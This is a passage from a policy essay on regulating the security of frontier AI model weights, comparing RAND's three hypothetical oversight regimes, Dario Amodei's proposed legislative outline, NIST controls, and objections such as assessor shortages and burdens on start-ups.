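Keeping the list up to date is harder, as HHS's slow revisions of the Security Rule show. Congress could let the agency change the list after a short comment period instead of a full rulemaking, and immediately if attackers defeat a listed measure. Congress could also keep each measure in force until the agency replaces it and let developers sue if the agency misses its deadline. That is safer than having measures expire unless the agency renews them, because the minimum requirements could then lapse through neglect, as the chemical programme did.

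Neither HIPAA nor the EU code requires prior approval of substitutes. A rule that does require it needs an exception for emergencies. If a listed product turns out to have a serious flaw, the developer should be able to replace it the same day and apply for approval within 72 hours.

The combination is untested, and the case for it rests on the failures of regimes that had only some of its parts.

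### RAND's three regimes

Mitch and colleagues outline three hypothetical regimes for AI developers, drawing on seven existing American regimes and 17 interviews, few of them with current employees of AI companies.

| | SAFE-AI | SecureAI Authorization | Frontier AI Security Standards Organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of high-risk models | Developers whose models federal agencies use | Developers that choose to join |
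| Who runs it | A new institute in the Commerce Department | The federal office that approves cloud services | An industry consortium |
| Requirements | Fixed baseline, plus outcomes for riskier models | Named and risk-based measures in three tiers | Measures that the industry helps to write |
| Who checks | Government inspectors and testers | An outside assessor | An outside auditor, then a committee |
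| Main sanction | Fines, suspension and publicity | Loss of federal authorisation | Loss of the certificate |
| RAND's rating for security | High | Medium | Medium-low |
| RAND's rating for burden on industry | High | Medium | Low |

These ratings are judgements, since none of the regimes exists. SAFE-AI is closest to the combined rule. Its baseline could match RAND's third security level, with outcome goals at the third and fourth levels. Developers would report incidents within 72 hours, including the weight thefts that California's definition leaves out. Government hackers from the National Security Agency or the cybersecurity agency CISA could carry out the test attacks. A developer that failed a test would typically get 30 days to fix a critical flaw and 90 days to fix a moderate one.

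SAFE-AI's weaknesses are in its details. The outline sets no date for revising its baseline. It also sorts developers by the computing power they use to train a model, with the strictest tier starting at 10²⁶ operations. If the computing power needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months, a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁶ operations today will need only about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in two years and fall into the middle tier. The regime's board could lower the threshold, but the threshold would not adjust automatically.

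The lowest tier has the opposite problem, because read literally it would require anyone who trains a small model to register it and certify compliance with the baseline. That would recreate the difficulty HIPAA has with a large population judging its own compliance, and would do so to protect models that few people would want to steal.

Mitch and colleagues suggest fines for critical violations that start at $10 million, with perhaps $5 million more for each day the violation continues, and a cap of around 2% of yearly revenue. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the cap would be $10 million, so the daily fines would add nothing.

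The SecureAI regime would cover only developers that sell to the government, and it might not cover the systems where they build their models. Mitch and colleagues point out that developers already offer models to federal agencies through approved cloud services without applying the full set of controls to their own development environments. The industry consortium would have the least control over its members, because a developer that disliked the requirements could leave.

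### Amodei's outline

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed five elements for federal legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the pace of the whole industry. Earlier in the year he had described transparency laws and chip export controls as "not enough".

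Under the testing element, auditors would use simulated cyberattacks to find out how well developers protect weights from theft, according to *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026). The auditor could be a federal agency or a government-licensed private organisation. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that the government could also block a release or the training of a new model if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei wants a defined procedure for such decisions, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

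The outline would require much more outside checking than any American law in force. Published accounts describe no list of security measures and no target level of protection, so an auditor would still have to decide what counts as a pass. A few hours later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed something similar, in which developers would have to demonstrate "sufficient safeguards" before going past certain levels of capability. Like "reasonable," "sufficient" leaves the standard unclear unless somebody defines it first.

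Evaluators inside companies would have "roughly employee-like access" to safety practices and risk controls, which would give regulators a far better view than OCR gets from uploaded documents. But each evaluator would also be a new insider whom a foreign intelligence service could try to recruit. Evaluators can review how a company controls its weights without access to the weights themselves, and a statute should specify this.

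Amodei runs a company that these rules would bind, and large companies can often bear regulation more easily than smaller rivals. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for the proposals outside Anthropic. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto whatever they passed.

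### NIST's controls for AI systems

NIST is the obvious source of well-drafted measures for the floor. Its 2024 guidance on developing generative AI securely suggests extra protection for weights in proportion to the risk, such as encryption, approval by several people and isolated networks. In August 2025 NIST proposed five "overlays", which select and adapt measures from its general security catalogue for particular uses of AI, and one of them is for AI developers. Mitch and colleagues wrote in 2025 that widely accepted technical standards would be essential to any future regime and were still under development.

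Many entries in NIST's catalogue contain blanks that each organisation fills in for itself, such as the number of failed logins before an account locks. The Defense Department's auditors and its chief information officer disagreed over this kind of gap. A regulator that adopted an overlay for frontier developers would need to fill in the blanks itself. Otherwise the rule would look prescriptive but still leave those choices to the developer.

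NIST's guidance is voluntary until a law or contract makes it binding. This is useful because engineers can revise a NIST document faster than HHS can revise a regulation. If a statute named a particular edition, the requirement would stay the same even after NIST updated its guidance. If the statute automatically adopted every future edition, NIST would in effect be writing law without having to weigh the cost. The six-monthly review would avoid both problems because the regulator would decide each time whether to adopt the latest edition.

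### The case against

Critics can fairly argue that the main burden is delay, since a frontier developer could easily pay for an assessment. Anthropic has delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve the security of its weights. Slower research could help foreign competitors that face no such rules, as Mitch and colleagues acknowledge, but a competitor that steals the weights gains even more.

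A security plan could help thieves, so an agency that held every developer's plan would be a tempting target. Anthropic's framework has developers publish a high-level description and give details to a designated agency on request. This protects the details, but the agency may rarely ask for them, just as OCR rarely asks to see a risk analysis in health care. A better rule would require inspectors to read every plan at the developer's offices and take no copies.

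New companies may struggle with fixed duties, as small defence contractors did. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July 2026, would scale its duties to the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Scaling by size makes sense for paperwork but much less for weights. A dangerous model is easiest to steal from a start-up with a small security team, so the duty to protect weights should depend on what the model can do. A regulator could help small developers by offering secured computing facilities or paying for their tests.

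A shortage of assessors is the most serious practical objection. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that evaluators were already struggling to keep pace with new models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a scale of assurance levels to make clear what an audit can and cannot conclude, and lists rapid growth in the number of auditors as one condition for the system to work. Testing weight security for 40 person-months at each of ten developers would take about 33 people working full-time for a year, far fewer than the defence programme needed. But few people can imitate a state's best hackers, and many of those work for governments or for the developers. Government testers would have to fill much of the gap at first.

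Private assessors also need oversight. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's framework would use ratings and an assignment system to stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator. It would also require at least one evaluator with no financial ties to the developer.

Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators are better at assessing what companies do than at writing detailed rules. If they are right, requiring a long list of specific measures would be a mistake. Their argument is strongest for new practices, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities, and weaker for two-person approval or ending a former employee's access, which are old measures that security specialists understand well.

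The remaining worry is that developers could perfect the ten listed measures and stop there, much as the state breach laws drew one health care organisation's investment towards encryption. Outcome goals, outside attacks and legal liability are meant to prevent that. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from being sued for failing to take reasonable care. Amodei also wants states to remain free to go further than federal law in most areas, whereas the FRONTIER Act would set uniform national standards.

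A rule about weights could also lead thieves to target whatever it leaves out. RAND warns that the methods developers use to train models more efficiently exist in code, documents, conversations and employees' memories, so developers can't confine them to a few servers. A thief who learned those methods could train a comparable model at much lower cost without stealing the original's weights. Controls on staff access and on data leaving the company would help, but a rule can't stop engineers who change jobs from remembering how a model works.
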